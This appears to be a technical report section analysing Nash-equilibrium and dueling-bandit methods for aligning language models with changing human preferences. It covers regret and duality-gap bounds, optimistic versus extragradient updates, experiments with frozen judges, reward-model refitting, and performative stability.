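In self-play on preferences, dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret is always zero because every policy ties with itself, so the duality gap is the useful score. When both players use the policy π_t, the gap in round t is

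2·max_q M_t(q, π_t),

which is twice the margin by which the best rival would beat the current policy under current preferences. A gap of 0.2 means that some rival would win 55 per cent of the time.

No learner can keep this gap small if preferences may change without limit. Suppose a coin toss before each round decides whether everyone prefers response a to response b or the reverse. If the policy gives a with probability p, the best rival's margin is 1 − p when people prefer a and p when they prefer b. The average is 1/2 whatever p is, so the best rival wins 75 per cent of the time on average and the total gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Past rounds don't help predict the next toss. Individual regret can still stay low, since no fixed policy can adjust to each toss either.

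### How much change the bounds allow

Any useful bound on the duality gap must therefore depend on how much the game changes. The paper measures this change in three ways, written here as E, C and W.

| Measure | What it adds up |
|---|---|
| E | The movement of both players' equilibrium policies from one round to the next, in total absolute probability |
| C | The square of the largest change in any payoff from one round to the next |
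| W | The largest difference between any payoff in a round and its average over all rounds |

All three are zero in a fixed game. They can differ greatly when the game changes, because a small change in payoffs can move an equilibrium far, while a large one can leave it in place. Let Q = C + min(E, W). Over T rounds, a single algorithm achieves all of the following bounds, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of options.

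| Score | Bound in a changing game | Bound in a fixed game |
|---|---|---|
| Individual regret | √(1 + Q) | Constant |
| Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret | The smaller of √((1 + C)(1 + E)) + E and 1 + W | Constant |
| Duality gap | The smaller of T^(3/4)·(1 + Q)^(1/4) and √T·(1 + Q^(3/2) + E·Q)^(1/2) | √T |

Suppose the preference between a and b moves steadily from 90–10 to 10–90 over 10,000 rounds. The winner changes once, which makes E equal to 4, and C is close to zero because each change in preference is tiny. If we generously set the hidden factors to 1, the total duality gap is at most about 500. The best rival then wins at most about 51.25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent against a policy that always gives a. If preferences move only from 55–45 to 45–55, the bound is still about 500, because the winner still changes once. But always giving a also has a total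 gap of 500 in this case, so the bound guarantees no improvement over a policy that never learns.

The algorithm can be run without knowing the speed of change in advance, whereas a developer using Nash-MD has to choose a step size. It runs several learners, each with double the step size of the one before, and a further learner sets their weights. For 10,000 rounds it uses seven of these learners, plus one for each possible response that always gives that response. Running the seven would take a lot of compute if each were a language model, and running one learner for every possible response would be infeasible.

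E also counts jumps that do no harm. In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) replace it with the movement of approximate equilibria, plus a penalty for how far these are from exact equilibrium. Suppose the share preferring *a* alternates between 50.001 and 49.999 per cent for 10,000 rounds. The winner switches every round, so the exact equilibrium moves about 20,000 in total by their measure of distance. A policy that always gives *a* never moves, and the most it could gain by switching adds up to 0.1 over the whole run. The new measure is therefore at most 0.1 times a constant.

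Their algorithm is optimistic gradient descent, which uses the last round's payoffs to predict the next round's. If the new measure and C both grow more slowly than T, almost all of the algorithm's policies are approximate equilibria of the games in their own rounds. This guarantee is closer to what a developer wants than one for the average policy, but the final policy could still be one of the exceptions. The method adjusts probabilities directly, then projects them back onto the set of valid distributions. Zhou and colleagues reject methods of this type for language models because the projection is intractable for a neural network.

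Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for games in which each player's payoff is strongly concave. The penalty for leaving the reference policy gives the preference game this property. If each game lasts for several rounds, the bound depends on the sum of the squared movements of the equilibrium, so a thousand movements of 0.001 count as 0.001 instead of 1. The tracking bound for Nash-MD grows in proportion to the speed of drift, so this result is another sign that the Nash-MD bound may be too loose when drift is slow.

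### Optimistic and extragradient updates

Some changing games are easy to play well even though the general bounds are uninformative for them. One example is the cycle of Ada, Ben and Cleo, in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3, when the direction of the cycle reverses at every step. This could happen if a developer alternated between two groups with opposite rankings when collecting comparisons. An equal mixture of the three responses is the winner at every step, so E is zero, but C and the bound on the duality gap both grow in proportion to T. Whether training finds the equal mixture depends on the method.

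Plain multiplicative weights circles the winner of a cycle and drifts outwards, even when preferences are fixed. Two modifications correct this. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones:

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η·[2P_t(y ≻ π_t) − P_{t−1}(y ≻ π_{t−1})] + constant.

The extragradient version computes each update twice, first as a trial step, as EGPO does. Both the extragradient and optimistic versions converge in fixed games with a suitable step size, but the optimistic version needs only one new set of win rates per step.

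Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games*, found that extragradient and the optimistic method can behave in opposite ways when payoffs repeat on a schedule. They studied games in which each player picks any list of numbers instead of a set of probabilities. If all the games share an equilibrium, extragradient converges to a shared equilibrium exponentially fast. In one example with two alternating games, the optimistic method moves away from equilibrium exponentially fast at any step size. The methods differ less when the payoffs settle down. Both converge if the changes shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and extragradient converges even if the changes shrink more slowly.

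Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games*, extended the result to policies that are probability distributions. In their example, each player has two options and the payoff matrix alternates in sign. With a small enough step size, optimistic multiplicative weights moves away from the shared equilibrium until the policies are almost deterministic. The extragradient version converges in any periodic game with a unique shared equilibrium that uses every option, provided the step size is small relative to the payoffs.

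That example is not a preference game, because its payoff matrix is symmetric rather than antisymmetric. A preference game with two responses can't have a unique winner that mixes them, so a test needs at least three. Feng and colleagues simulate rock–paper–scissors in both directions, but always alongside games that are not antisymmetric. The reversing cycle isolates the effect. The following calculation, done for this report, shows what happens near the equal mixture.

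### A cycle that reverses at every step

The policy's log-probabilities differ from those of the equal mixture by three numbers that sum to zero, which a single complex number z can represent. In the cycle, the win rates push z at right angles to its current direction. If each response beats the next with probability p, then for small deviations one step of plain multiplicative weights is

z_{t+1} = (1 + i·c·s_t)·z_t, where c = η(p − 1/2)/√3,

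and s_t is 1 or −1 according to the direction of the cycle. The distance from the equal mixture grows by a factor of √(1 + c²) at every step, whatever the direction.

An extragradient step multiplies z by 1 + i·c·s_t − c². The sideways push is the same, but the trial step adds an inward pull of c², which does not depend on the direction because s_t² = 1. The distance therefore shrinks whenever c is below 1.

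The optimistic update is

z_{t+1} = z_t + i·c·(2s_t·z_t − s_{t−1}·z_{t−1}).

When the direction alternates, s_{t−1} = −s_t, so the correction has the wrong sign. Over two steps the distance eventually grows by the larger root of

λ² − (1 + 4c²)λ + c² = 0.

This root is greater than 1 for every positive c and is about 1 + 3c² for small c. The table uses p = 2/3 and a step size of 1.

| Method | Change in distance over two steps, fixed direction | Change in distance over two steps, alternating direction |
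|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| Optimistic version | −0.9% | +2.8% |
| Extragradient version | −0.9% | −0.9% |

After 200 steps of alternation, a small deviation from the equal mixture grows to about 16 times its initial size under the optimistic method and shrinks by 60 per cent under extragradient. Extragradient also converges to the equal mixture from starting points further away, because the convergence theorem of Feng and colleagues covers this game.

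A reversal at every step is an extreme case. For small steps, the distance under the optimistic method grows at an average rate of c²(1/2 − ρ) per step, where ρ is the average of s_t·s_{t−1}. This rate is negative when the direction reverses on fewer than one step in four, so slow drift alone does not make the optimistic method diverge here. If the direction is random at each step, ρ is zero and the optimistic method does exactly as well as plain multiplicative weights.

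The extragradient calculation also assumes that people's preferences are the same in both halves of a step. If the developer needs a fresh batch of comparisons to evaluate the trial policy, preferences may change between the two batches. The average growth rate per update is then c²(1/2 − ρ), as it is for optimism, except that ρ now measures how well the directions of the two batches agree. Extragradient therefore loses its advantage over optimism, even though it uses twice as many batches. A frozen preference model can apply the same preferences to both halves, but a developer who relies on people has to collect the two batches close together in time.

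When the games in the schedule have different equilibria, extragradient may not reach any of them. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it settled into a repeating sequence of policies, none of which was an equilibrium of any game in the schedule. The optimistic method went to the boundary. They have no proof that this happens in general.

### What this means for EGPO and the optimistic preference method

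EGPO keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, whereas Chen and colleagues use the optimistic version without that penalty. Both convergence proofs assume a fixed preference function.

The penalty matters more than the choice between the two methods. It shrinks a deviation by about ητ per step, while the outward push is proportional to η², so the penalty outweighs the push if the step size η is small enough. If the reference policy is uniform, an optimistic method with the penalty is stable in the alternating cycle when η is below about 2τ/(p − 1/2)², which is about 0.7 at p = 2/3 and τ = 0.01. The risk of instability is therefore greatest for the unpenalised method of Chen and colleagues, which has nothing to counteract the push.

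Their method also needs time before its fast convergence begins. If the policy starts close to a single response, neglected responses can take a long time to become common enough to matter. The proven bound on this initial phase grows with the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability that the limiting winner gives to any response. Halving ε multiplies this part of the bound by 64. Chen and colleagues say that the bound is not tight, but if preferences change before the initial phase ends, the theorem gives no guarantee about the result. They tested the method on simulated games and lacked the computing resources to fine-tune a large language model.

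EGPO has been tested this way with a fixed judge. Its two best checkpoints beat the reference policy about 77 per cent of the time and won every pairing with checkpoints from five other methods, though the closest pairings were only 51 to 49. Zhou and colleagues also prove that random errors in the win rates don't change EGPO's convergence rate and add only a constant error. The proof assumes the errors average to zero given the current policy. Drift breaks this assumption because outdated win rates are wrong in the same direction many times in a row.

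### One comparison at a time

All these results assume that the learner sees the win rate of every response against the current policy. A dueling bandit algorithm instead chooses two of K responses in each round and learns only which one wins.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, define the regret in round t against a benchmark response j as

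½·[P_t(j ≻ first choice) + P_t(j ≻ second choice) − 1].

Regret is the benchmark's average win rate against the two choices, minus 1/2. Static regret uses the same benchmark for the whole run, while dynamic regret uses one that can change.

Dudík and colleagues had already shown that two competing learners can keep static regret low even when an adversary picks the preferences. Saha and Gupta give that algorithm's regret, for K responses and T rounds, as √(KT·log N), up to logarithmic factors, measured against the best of N policies that may take the prompt into account. They also say it is computationally intractable for arbitrary sets of prompts. Their own algorithm also runs two learners against each other, but it doesn't use prompts, and its regret is about √(KT). Because each learner sees only one outcome per round, it divides its reward by the probability of the response it chose, so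 a win by a response chosen one time in ten counts ten times as much. This makes the estimates roughly right on average but very noisy for rare responses. To limit the noise, each learner chooses uniformly at random in a fraction √(K·ln K/T) of rounds, which is about 1.5 per cent for 10 responses and 100,000 rounds.

For dynamic regret, Saha and Gupta make one change, which is to also give every response a small share of the total weight, about 2.7/T, after each round. This keeps each response's weight from falling too low, so the recovery time after a reversal depends on the logarithm of T instead of on how long the old preferences lasted, as it does under multiplicative weights.

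If the benchmark stays the same within each of S stretches, the dynamic regret is at most about √(SKT), provided the developer knows S when setting the step size. Otherwise the bound is S√(KT). These bounds are no use when preferences drift continuously, because the best benchmark may then change very often. A separate bound uses V, which adds up the largest change in any entry of P from each round to the next:

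V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

A simple argument leads to the same formula. Suppose a learner starts afresh every w rounds. Learning adds regret of about √(Kw) in each window, or T·√(K/w) in total, and outdated information adds about wV in total. The two are equal at w = K^(1/3)·(T/V)^(2/3), where each is about V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The best window length is therefore proportional to (V/T)^(−2/3), where V/T is the speed of drift. The best number of stored comparisons for IPO followed the same rule.

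For example, with 100,000 comparisons among 10 responses and four abrupt changes in preferences, S is 5 and the regret is at most about 2,240, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The benchmark therefore wins at most 52.2 per cent of the time on average, or 55 per cent if S is unknown. If preferences drift so that V is 0.5, the regret bound is about 3,680 and the benchmark wins at most 53.7 per cent of the time.

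These bounds all hold even when no single response beats all the others. If preferences stay constant over a stretch and regret within it is small, the mixture of responses the learner chose during that stretch is close to its von Neumann winner, by the same argument as for SPO. But a developer would need to know when the stretch began to use that mixture, and the bound does not cover the latest policy.

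A benchmark that can switch in every round is too demanding when preferences form a cycle. In the cycle with majorities of 2/3, suppose the learner draws two responses from the exact Nash equilibrium and the benchmark is the best reply to that pair. The benchmark beats them 61 per cent of the time on average, even though preferences never change and the learner is playing optimally. It also switches in almost every round, so the number of switches S is close to the number of rounds T and the bound guarantees nothing. *ANACONDA* avoids the problem by assuming that every round has a Condorcet winner and counting how often that winner changes.

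### Why the number of responses makes the bounds uninformative

The following table repeats the example with more responses. It still uses 100,000 comparisons, with S = 5 in one case and V = 0.5 in the other.

| Number of responses K | Benchmark's win rate, abrupt changes | Benchmark's win rate, gradual drift | Comparisons needed to reach 55% with abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.2% | 53.7% | 20,000 |
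| 1,000 | 72% | 67% | 2 million |
| 1 million | No guarantee | No guarantee | 2 billion |

For the 100-token responses in the earlier SPO calculation, K has about 470 digits. The SPO bound depended on K only through its logarithm. Here the learner must find out by trial which responses people now prefer, so K itself appears in the bound.

Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate in general. Their lower bounds allow for preferences where comparing two responses gives no information about any other pair. A response that lost last week might beat everything today, and the learner would have to try it again to find out. People's preferences over text are far more regular. If users start to prefer shorter answers, a few hundred comparisons can be enough to detect the change, and a language model can apply it to responses that nobody has judged.

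The bounds in K therefore don't show whether a language model can follow changing preferences, because they don't account for how well the model generalises or how regular the change is. A bound based on the number of candidate policies would only partly help, because the rate Dudík and colleagues obtained depends on the logarithm of that number but still contains √K.

The results do apply directly when there are few options. If a developer has ten finished models and shows users responses from two of them at a time, each model is one option, so K is 10. The first row of the table then gives a realistic idea of how many comparisons the developer needs to keep choosing well as users' preferences change.

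### Counting only the changes that matter

S and V can both be large when preferences change in ways that hardly affect the best choice. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, ask whether a learner can avoid extra regret from changes that don't matter. They assume that each round has a Condorcet winner and measure regret against it. A significant shift occurs only when every response has built up substantial regret over some period since the last significant shift, so none occurs while one response stays nearly as good as the best.

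Ideally, a learner would achieve regret of about √(LKT) without knowing L, the number of significant shifts, in advance. Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can do this for all preferences with a Condorcet winner. It remains impossible under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if b beats a and a beats c, then b beats c by at least the larger of those two margins. The rate becomes achievable if preferences also satisfy a triangle inequality, under which b's margin over c is at most the sum of b's margin over a and a's margin over c. Preferences that form a cycle satisfy neither condition.

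An example worked out here shows the source of the difficulty. A coin toss before each round decides whether everyone prefers b to c or everyone prefers c to b. Response a always loses to the favourite by 49.99 to 50.01 and beats the other by 50.01 to 49.99. Always choosing a is therefore almost perfect, and no significant shift occurs in 100,000 rounds. But averaged over the coin toss, every comparison between two different responses is exactly 50–50, so a learner can't tell from the record of wins and losses which of the three is safe.

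If the labels are assigned at random, the learner can do no better than guess. It chooses one of the two risky responses two-thirds of the time, and half of those choices always lose to the favourite. On average, the favourite beats the learner's choices about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50.01 per cent for someone who knew to choose a. The regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though no significant shift ever occurs.

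A second comparison in the same round would solve the problem. If the learner compares b with c twice before the next toss, it gets the same answer both times, but if it compares a with b twice, the answers differ about half the time. After enough rounds, the learner can tell that a is the safe choice. Extragradient's advantage in the reversing cycle also comes from measuring the same preferences twice.

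If the coin decides which of two kinds of people answers, and nobody's preferences change, the second comparison has to come from the same person. The population's preference function is then a fixed three-way tie, and every policy is a von Neumann winner. A policy that always gives b wins as often as one that always gives a, even though half the people would always choose c over b and nobody more than slightly prefers another response to a.

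## Frozen judges and relearned preference models in training runs

The tracking bounds concern preferences that change during training. The main language-model experiments with these methods do not test that case, because each uses the same judge throughout. Munos and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their summarisation run. So did two later studies that collected new comparisons over three rounds, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind SPPO).

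| Experiment | Judge in every round of training | Judge at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | A preference model with 3 billion parameters, fitted to about 93,000 human comparisons | PaLM 2 Large |
| Tsai and colleagues, main runs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Tsai and colleagues, alternative runs | Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral Large | GPT-4o |
| Wu and colleagues, main run | ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini |

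No people judged responses while these models were training, so a change in anyone's preferences could not have reached the training data.

### A different judge at test time

Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models for 10,000 steps each, all starting from the same supervised model, which was also the reference policy. The models differed mainly in the opponent they trained against, and a baseline used ordinary RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same human comparisons. PaLM 2 Large then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points.

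| Opponent in training | Score against the RLHF baseline, training judge | Win rate against the RLHF baseline, PaLM 2 | Win rate against the reference policy, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy | 76.9% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.5 on the reference policy | 66.1% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| The current policy (self-play) | 74.1% | 48.9% | 98.3% |
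| The reference policy alone | 16.7% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The model in the first row beat all thirteen others under both judges, although its narrowest win under PaLM 2 was 53 to 47. The model in the last row beat the reference policy 94 per cent of the time but lost to every other trained model, so a win rate against one opponent can be a poor guide to how a model does against others. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to the preference model by training against a single opponent. It did about equally badly against the baseline under both judges, so the fixed opponent seems a more likely cause than a quirk of the training judge.

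The training judge's scores include the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so they are not plain win rates. This report uses the published figures to estimate the largest possible penalties. Against the reference policy, which has no penalty, self-play scored 98.1 per cent under the training judge and the RLHF baseline scored 97.5 per cent. A win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the penalties lowered these scores by at most 1.9 and 2.5 points. Self-play's win rate against the baseline under the training judge was therefore between about 72 and 76 per cent, with a further sampling error of about three points. With PaLM 2 as the judge, that win rate was 49 per cent, so changing the judge removed self-play's whole advantage.

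The win rate fell by at least 22 points, so the two preference functions must differ by at least that much in some entries of P. With δ = 0.22, the earlier bound guarantees the old winner a win rate of only 28 per cent under the new judge. The bound on the movement of the regularised equilibrium, δ/τ, is about 28 at the τ of 0.008 used in training, although the movement cannot exceed 2. The best model did far better under PaLM 2 than the guaranteed win rate, but it faced only thirteen rivals, and nobody trained a policy specifically to beat it under PaLM 2.

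The comparison is also a poor substitute for a change in people's preferences. The game-trained models had trained for 10,000 steps against the same preference model that produced the first column of scores, while the baseline had learned from a separate reward model. Some of the advantage the game-trained models lost may have come from exploiting errors in that preference model that a new judge would not share. That part of the advantage would have disappeared even if people's preferences had stayed the same. The judge also changed only after training had finished, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the methods would have followed the change.

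### A frozen judge whose ratings still fell

Tsai and colleagues studied direct Nash optimisation, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024. In each round, the model wrote five responses to every prompt. GPT-4o rated these and one response of its own from 0 to 6, and pairs with a large enough gap in ratings, usually two points, became training data for a DPO update. Each of the three rounds used a different third of about 64,000 prompts.

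Tsai and colleagues tested the models on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. Adjusted for response length, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent. But GPT-4o was the teacher, the training judge, the opponent and the test judge, so the models may have learned to write like GPT-4o as well as to write better. When Llama 3.1 70B supplied the training ratings instead, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 40.1 per cent. This may be because GPT-4o's ratings were more accurate, or because GPT-4o favours models trained on its own ratings. Tsai and colleagues cannot tell which, because GPT-4o judged the test in both cases.

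One of their measurements looks like drift, although the judge did not change. In the Llama run, the average rating of GPT-4o's own responses fell from 4.86 in the first round to 4.42 in the second and 4.26 in the third, even though GPT-4o wrote them all independently of the model in training. The prompts differed between rounds, so harder prompts could explain the fall. The model's improvement could also explain it, because GPT-4o rated all six responses to a prompt together, and the average rating of the model's responses rose from 3.28 to about 4.5.

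The second explanation would matter for the theory because P(y ≻ y') depends only on the prompt and two responses, while a judge that rates six responses together may rank two of them differently depending on the other four. The policy in training writes most of those four, so the effective preference function could change with the policy even though the judge is frozen. A developer could check this by having the judge rate the first round's teacher responses again, alongside the latest model's new responses to the same prompts.

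The study also provides some evidence for reusing old comparisons. Each round added up to 30 per cent of the previous round's pairs and 15 per cent of those from the round before, with their original ratings. About half of the training pairs in Mistral's last round could therefore have come from earlier rounds. For a Llama model that began with a stage of supervised training, removing the old pairs lowered the final adjusted win rate from 44.9 to 35.0 per cent, and the unadjusted win rate by 3.5 points. This result comes from one training run per setting and depends on the judge being frozen, which meant that its old ratings were no more outdated than its new ones.

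In multiplayer Nash preference optimisation, the opponents change between rounds while the judge, ArmoRM, stays fixed. The policy trains against a weighted combination of its own earlier versions instead of a single opponent. After three rounds starting from Gemma 2 9B, it scored 57.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 52.3 on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following. INPO, a two-player method with a squared loss like IPO's, scored 56.1 and 48.0. Because ArmoRM gives each response a score, its preferences cannot form a cycle, so the main run could not test whether the method handles cycles.

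Wu and colleagues also tried giving each player a different reward model as judge, keeping each judge fixed throughout training. With different judges, one player's gain is no longer the other's loss, and the method has no convergence guarantee. The three resulting models scored between 56.0 and 59.6 on AlpacaEval and between 50.3 and 51.2 on Arena-Hard.

Both studies used SPPO, the older self-play method, as a baseline. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it scored 56.0 on AlpacaEval but 43.9 on Arena-Hard, about a point below the model before preference training. Tsai and colleagues also found that it finished slightly below its starting point, but they tuned only the learning rate and drew no conclusion about the method.

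### Refitting the model while people stay the same

Developers who collect new comparisons usually refit the preference model, so the judge changes between rounds even if people's preferences don't. This is a bigger problem for a reward model than for a pairwise preference model, because the best-fitting reward can depend on which policy generated the responses, even with unlimited data.

Munos and colleagues trace this dependence to average win rates. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to responses from a policy π correctly predicts each response's average win rate against π, even if it mispredicts the outcomes of individual pairs. Changing how often π gives a particular response changes those averages, and so can change the reward.

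When preferences form a cycle, refitting the reward each round can keep the policy changing indefinitely. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3. In each round, a developer fits a reward only to comparisons from the latest policy, then trains until the response with the highest reward has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. The calculation below is this report's own and starts with a policy that favours y₁.

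| Round | Response favoured by the policy that wrote the data | Average win rates of y₁, y₂ and y₃ | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | 50.0%, 45.8%, 54.2% | y₃ |
| 2 | y₃ | 45.8%, 54.2%, 50.0% | y₂ |
| 3 | y₂ | 54.2%, 50.0%, 45.8% | y₁ |

The fourth round repeats the first. From the rewards alone, people would seem to change their favourite every round, although their preferences are constant. A pairwise model would recover the same three probabilities of 2/3 each time, so its equilibrium would not move. Fitting one reward to the pooled data from all three rounds would also stop the rotation, because every pair would be equally common, so the three rewards would be equal.

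For this reason Munos and colleagues expect that a developer can keep a preference model from one round to the next and add new data to it, whereas a reward model must be relearned completely. They did not refit either kind of model to test this. In their one comparison of the two, the preference model agreed with human ratings on about 78 per cent of a high-confidence test set and the reward model on about 76 per cent. These figures measure how often each model picks the response that raters preferred, but the guarantee of 1/2 − δ depends on how close the model's probabilities are to the true ones.

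Limited data also weakens the argument for pairwise models. If a policy gives each of two responses 1 per cent of the time, only about two in 10,000 sampled pairs compare one with the other. A preference model therefore has to infer from similar pairs how likely one is to be preferred to the other, and its estimate can depend on which pairs the policy produced. A model too simple to represent every preference has the same problem as a reward model.

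Collecting more comparisons from the current policy may not fill these gaps. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which INPO rarely collects the comparisons it needs. Their result implies that, with a penalty strength of 0.01, the policy could still be a constant distance from equilibrium with 95 per cent probability after about 900 million samples. At a strength of 0.1, the same formula gives no useful minimum for the number of samples needed. They propose sampling some responses from a second policy, trained to find opponents in parts of the game that the data cover poorly. Their analysis still assumes one fixed preference function, and they note that most earlier analyses also assume that the function is known.

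The last limit is that the population must stay the same. If it changes, a model fitted to data from both periods estimates a mixture of old and new preferences, as with the stored comparisons in IPO. Keeping the old model and adding new data then preserves outdated preferences as well as useful information.

### Four rounds of relearning a reward model

The closest experimental evidence on refitting is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward after responses have stopped improving by the standard the reward was meant to capture. Iterated RLHF is intended to prevent this by collecting comparisons of the latest policy's responses, refitting the reward model and training the policy again.

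Wolf and colleagues replaced human labellers with a fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters, which they call the gold model. It labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. Because the gold model could also score the finished policies, they measured directly how far the learned reward had diverged from the gold model's scores.

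| Carried between rounds | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | The latest one, a combination of all their scores, or an average of their parameters | Combining models added little at 70 million parameters and more at 160 million |
| Policy | The original model, the latest policy, or a point between the two | Restarting from the original was the most reliable |

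The gap between the learned reward and the gold score narrowed with each round when the developers kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy each time. The first round's policies collapsed to negative gold scores once their KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at similar divergences, however the developers combined the comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

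Continuing from the latest policy was much less successful. Once a policy had over-optimised an early reward model, better reward models in later rounds did not repair it, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's loss of variety during prolonged training. The judge has little chance to favour responses that the policy has almost stopped producing, as in the reversal example with multiplicative weights.

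These results concern reward models, and the gold model gives every response a single score, so its preferences contain no cycles. The experiment therefore cannot test whether pairwise models are less sensitive to the policy that supplies their data. It does show that refitting can correct a judge's errors when the standard used to label the responses stays fixed.

If that standard changed, the best options might change too. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a to b during the first three rounds and only 40 per cent do in the fourth. If every round supplies equally many comparisons of this pair, pooling all four rounds gives an estimate of 55 per cent for a, so the model still favours a when most people now prefer b. The pooled estimate would not reach a tie until the sixth round. Restarting the policy would still help, because the new policy would then carry over old preferences only through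 the data.

### Errors that more comparisons can remove

Pooling more rounds of data reduces sampling error but makes the estimate lag further behind drifting preferences. Suppose people compare the same two responses 1,000 times per round and split about evenly. The standard error of the pooled estimate falls from 1.6 percentage points after one round to 0.5 after twelve. But if the share preferring the first response rises by two points every round, the twelve-round estimate is on average 11 points too low.

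Gaps in coverage shrink only if the new comparisons include responses that the existing data covers poorly. A larger sample from the same policy may leave the gaps almost unchanged.

If a refitted preference model differs from its predecessor mainly on kinds of response that were rare in the old data, the likely explanation is better coverage in the new data. Drift in people's preferences is more likely if the models differ on pairs that people had already compared many times, provided that the developer has not changed the instructions, the annotators or the structure of the model.

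A more direct check is to have people compare the same old response pairs in each round. Because the responses do not change, the policy's progress cannot alter what people are comparing. Detecting a five-percentage-point change on one evenly divided pair takes about 1,600 comparisons in each of two rounds, assuming a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If a developer suspects a general shift, such as towards shorter answers, the comparisons can be spread over many pairs that differ in length.

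## When preferences respond to the policy

Asking people to compare the same pairs of responses in every round shows whether their preferences have changed, but not why. The model itself may be changing them. If people get used to the responses they see, each retrained model alters the preferences measured in the next round.

Let P_π(y ≻ y') be the probability that people prefer y to y' after living with policy π. For any given π this is an ordinary antisymmetric preference function with its own winner. A stable policy is the winner under the preferences it brings about or, with the penalty for leaving the reference policy μ, the regularised equilibrium under them:

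π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P_π(y ≻ π)/τ).

π now appears on the right-hand side both as the opponent and as the cause of the preferences. If a developer deploys a stable policy, waits for people to adjust, collects new comparisons and retrains to convergence, they get the same policy back.

### Stability and optimality in prediction

The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which studies models that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that the first model brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about.

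A version of their coin example shows how the two differ. Suppose that announcing a forecast f makes a coin land heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2f. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 is too high, because the coin then lands heads only about 77 per cent of the time, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

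*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates stable models to Nash equilibria, in which each side does its best given what the other is doing. It relates optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one side commits first and anticipates the other's response.

### When a stable policy exists and when it is unique

Let F(π) be the regularised equilibrium under P_π, which is the policy a developer gets by retraining fully after deploying π. A stable policy is a fixed point of F. If P_π changes continuously with π, then F is continuous, because the equilibrium moves by at most δ/τ when no preference changes by more than δ. The policies over finitely many responses form a closed, bounded, convex set, and any continuous map from such a set to itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, so a stable policy exists.

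Without the penalty, F can jump and have several values. Kakutani's theorem covers this case, because the von Neumann winners for any P form a convex set and have the continuity property that Brandl and colleagues proved. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses the same theorem to show that stable solutions exist in its setting. Neither theorem guarantees a stable policy among those that a given neural network can represent, because these may not form a convex set.

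Continuity can fail in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can receive extra help, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. They also recall a simple case with no stable model, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Whatever the forecast, a different one would have had lower error on the resulting outcome, so retraining keeps alternating between 0 and 1.

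There is exactly one stable policy if preferences respond weakly enough. The argument, worked out here, needs a measure of the response. Let L be a number such that when two policies differ by D in total absolute probability, no entry of P differs by more than L·D. The two retrained policies then differ by at most

(L/τ)·D.

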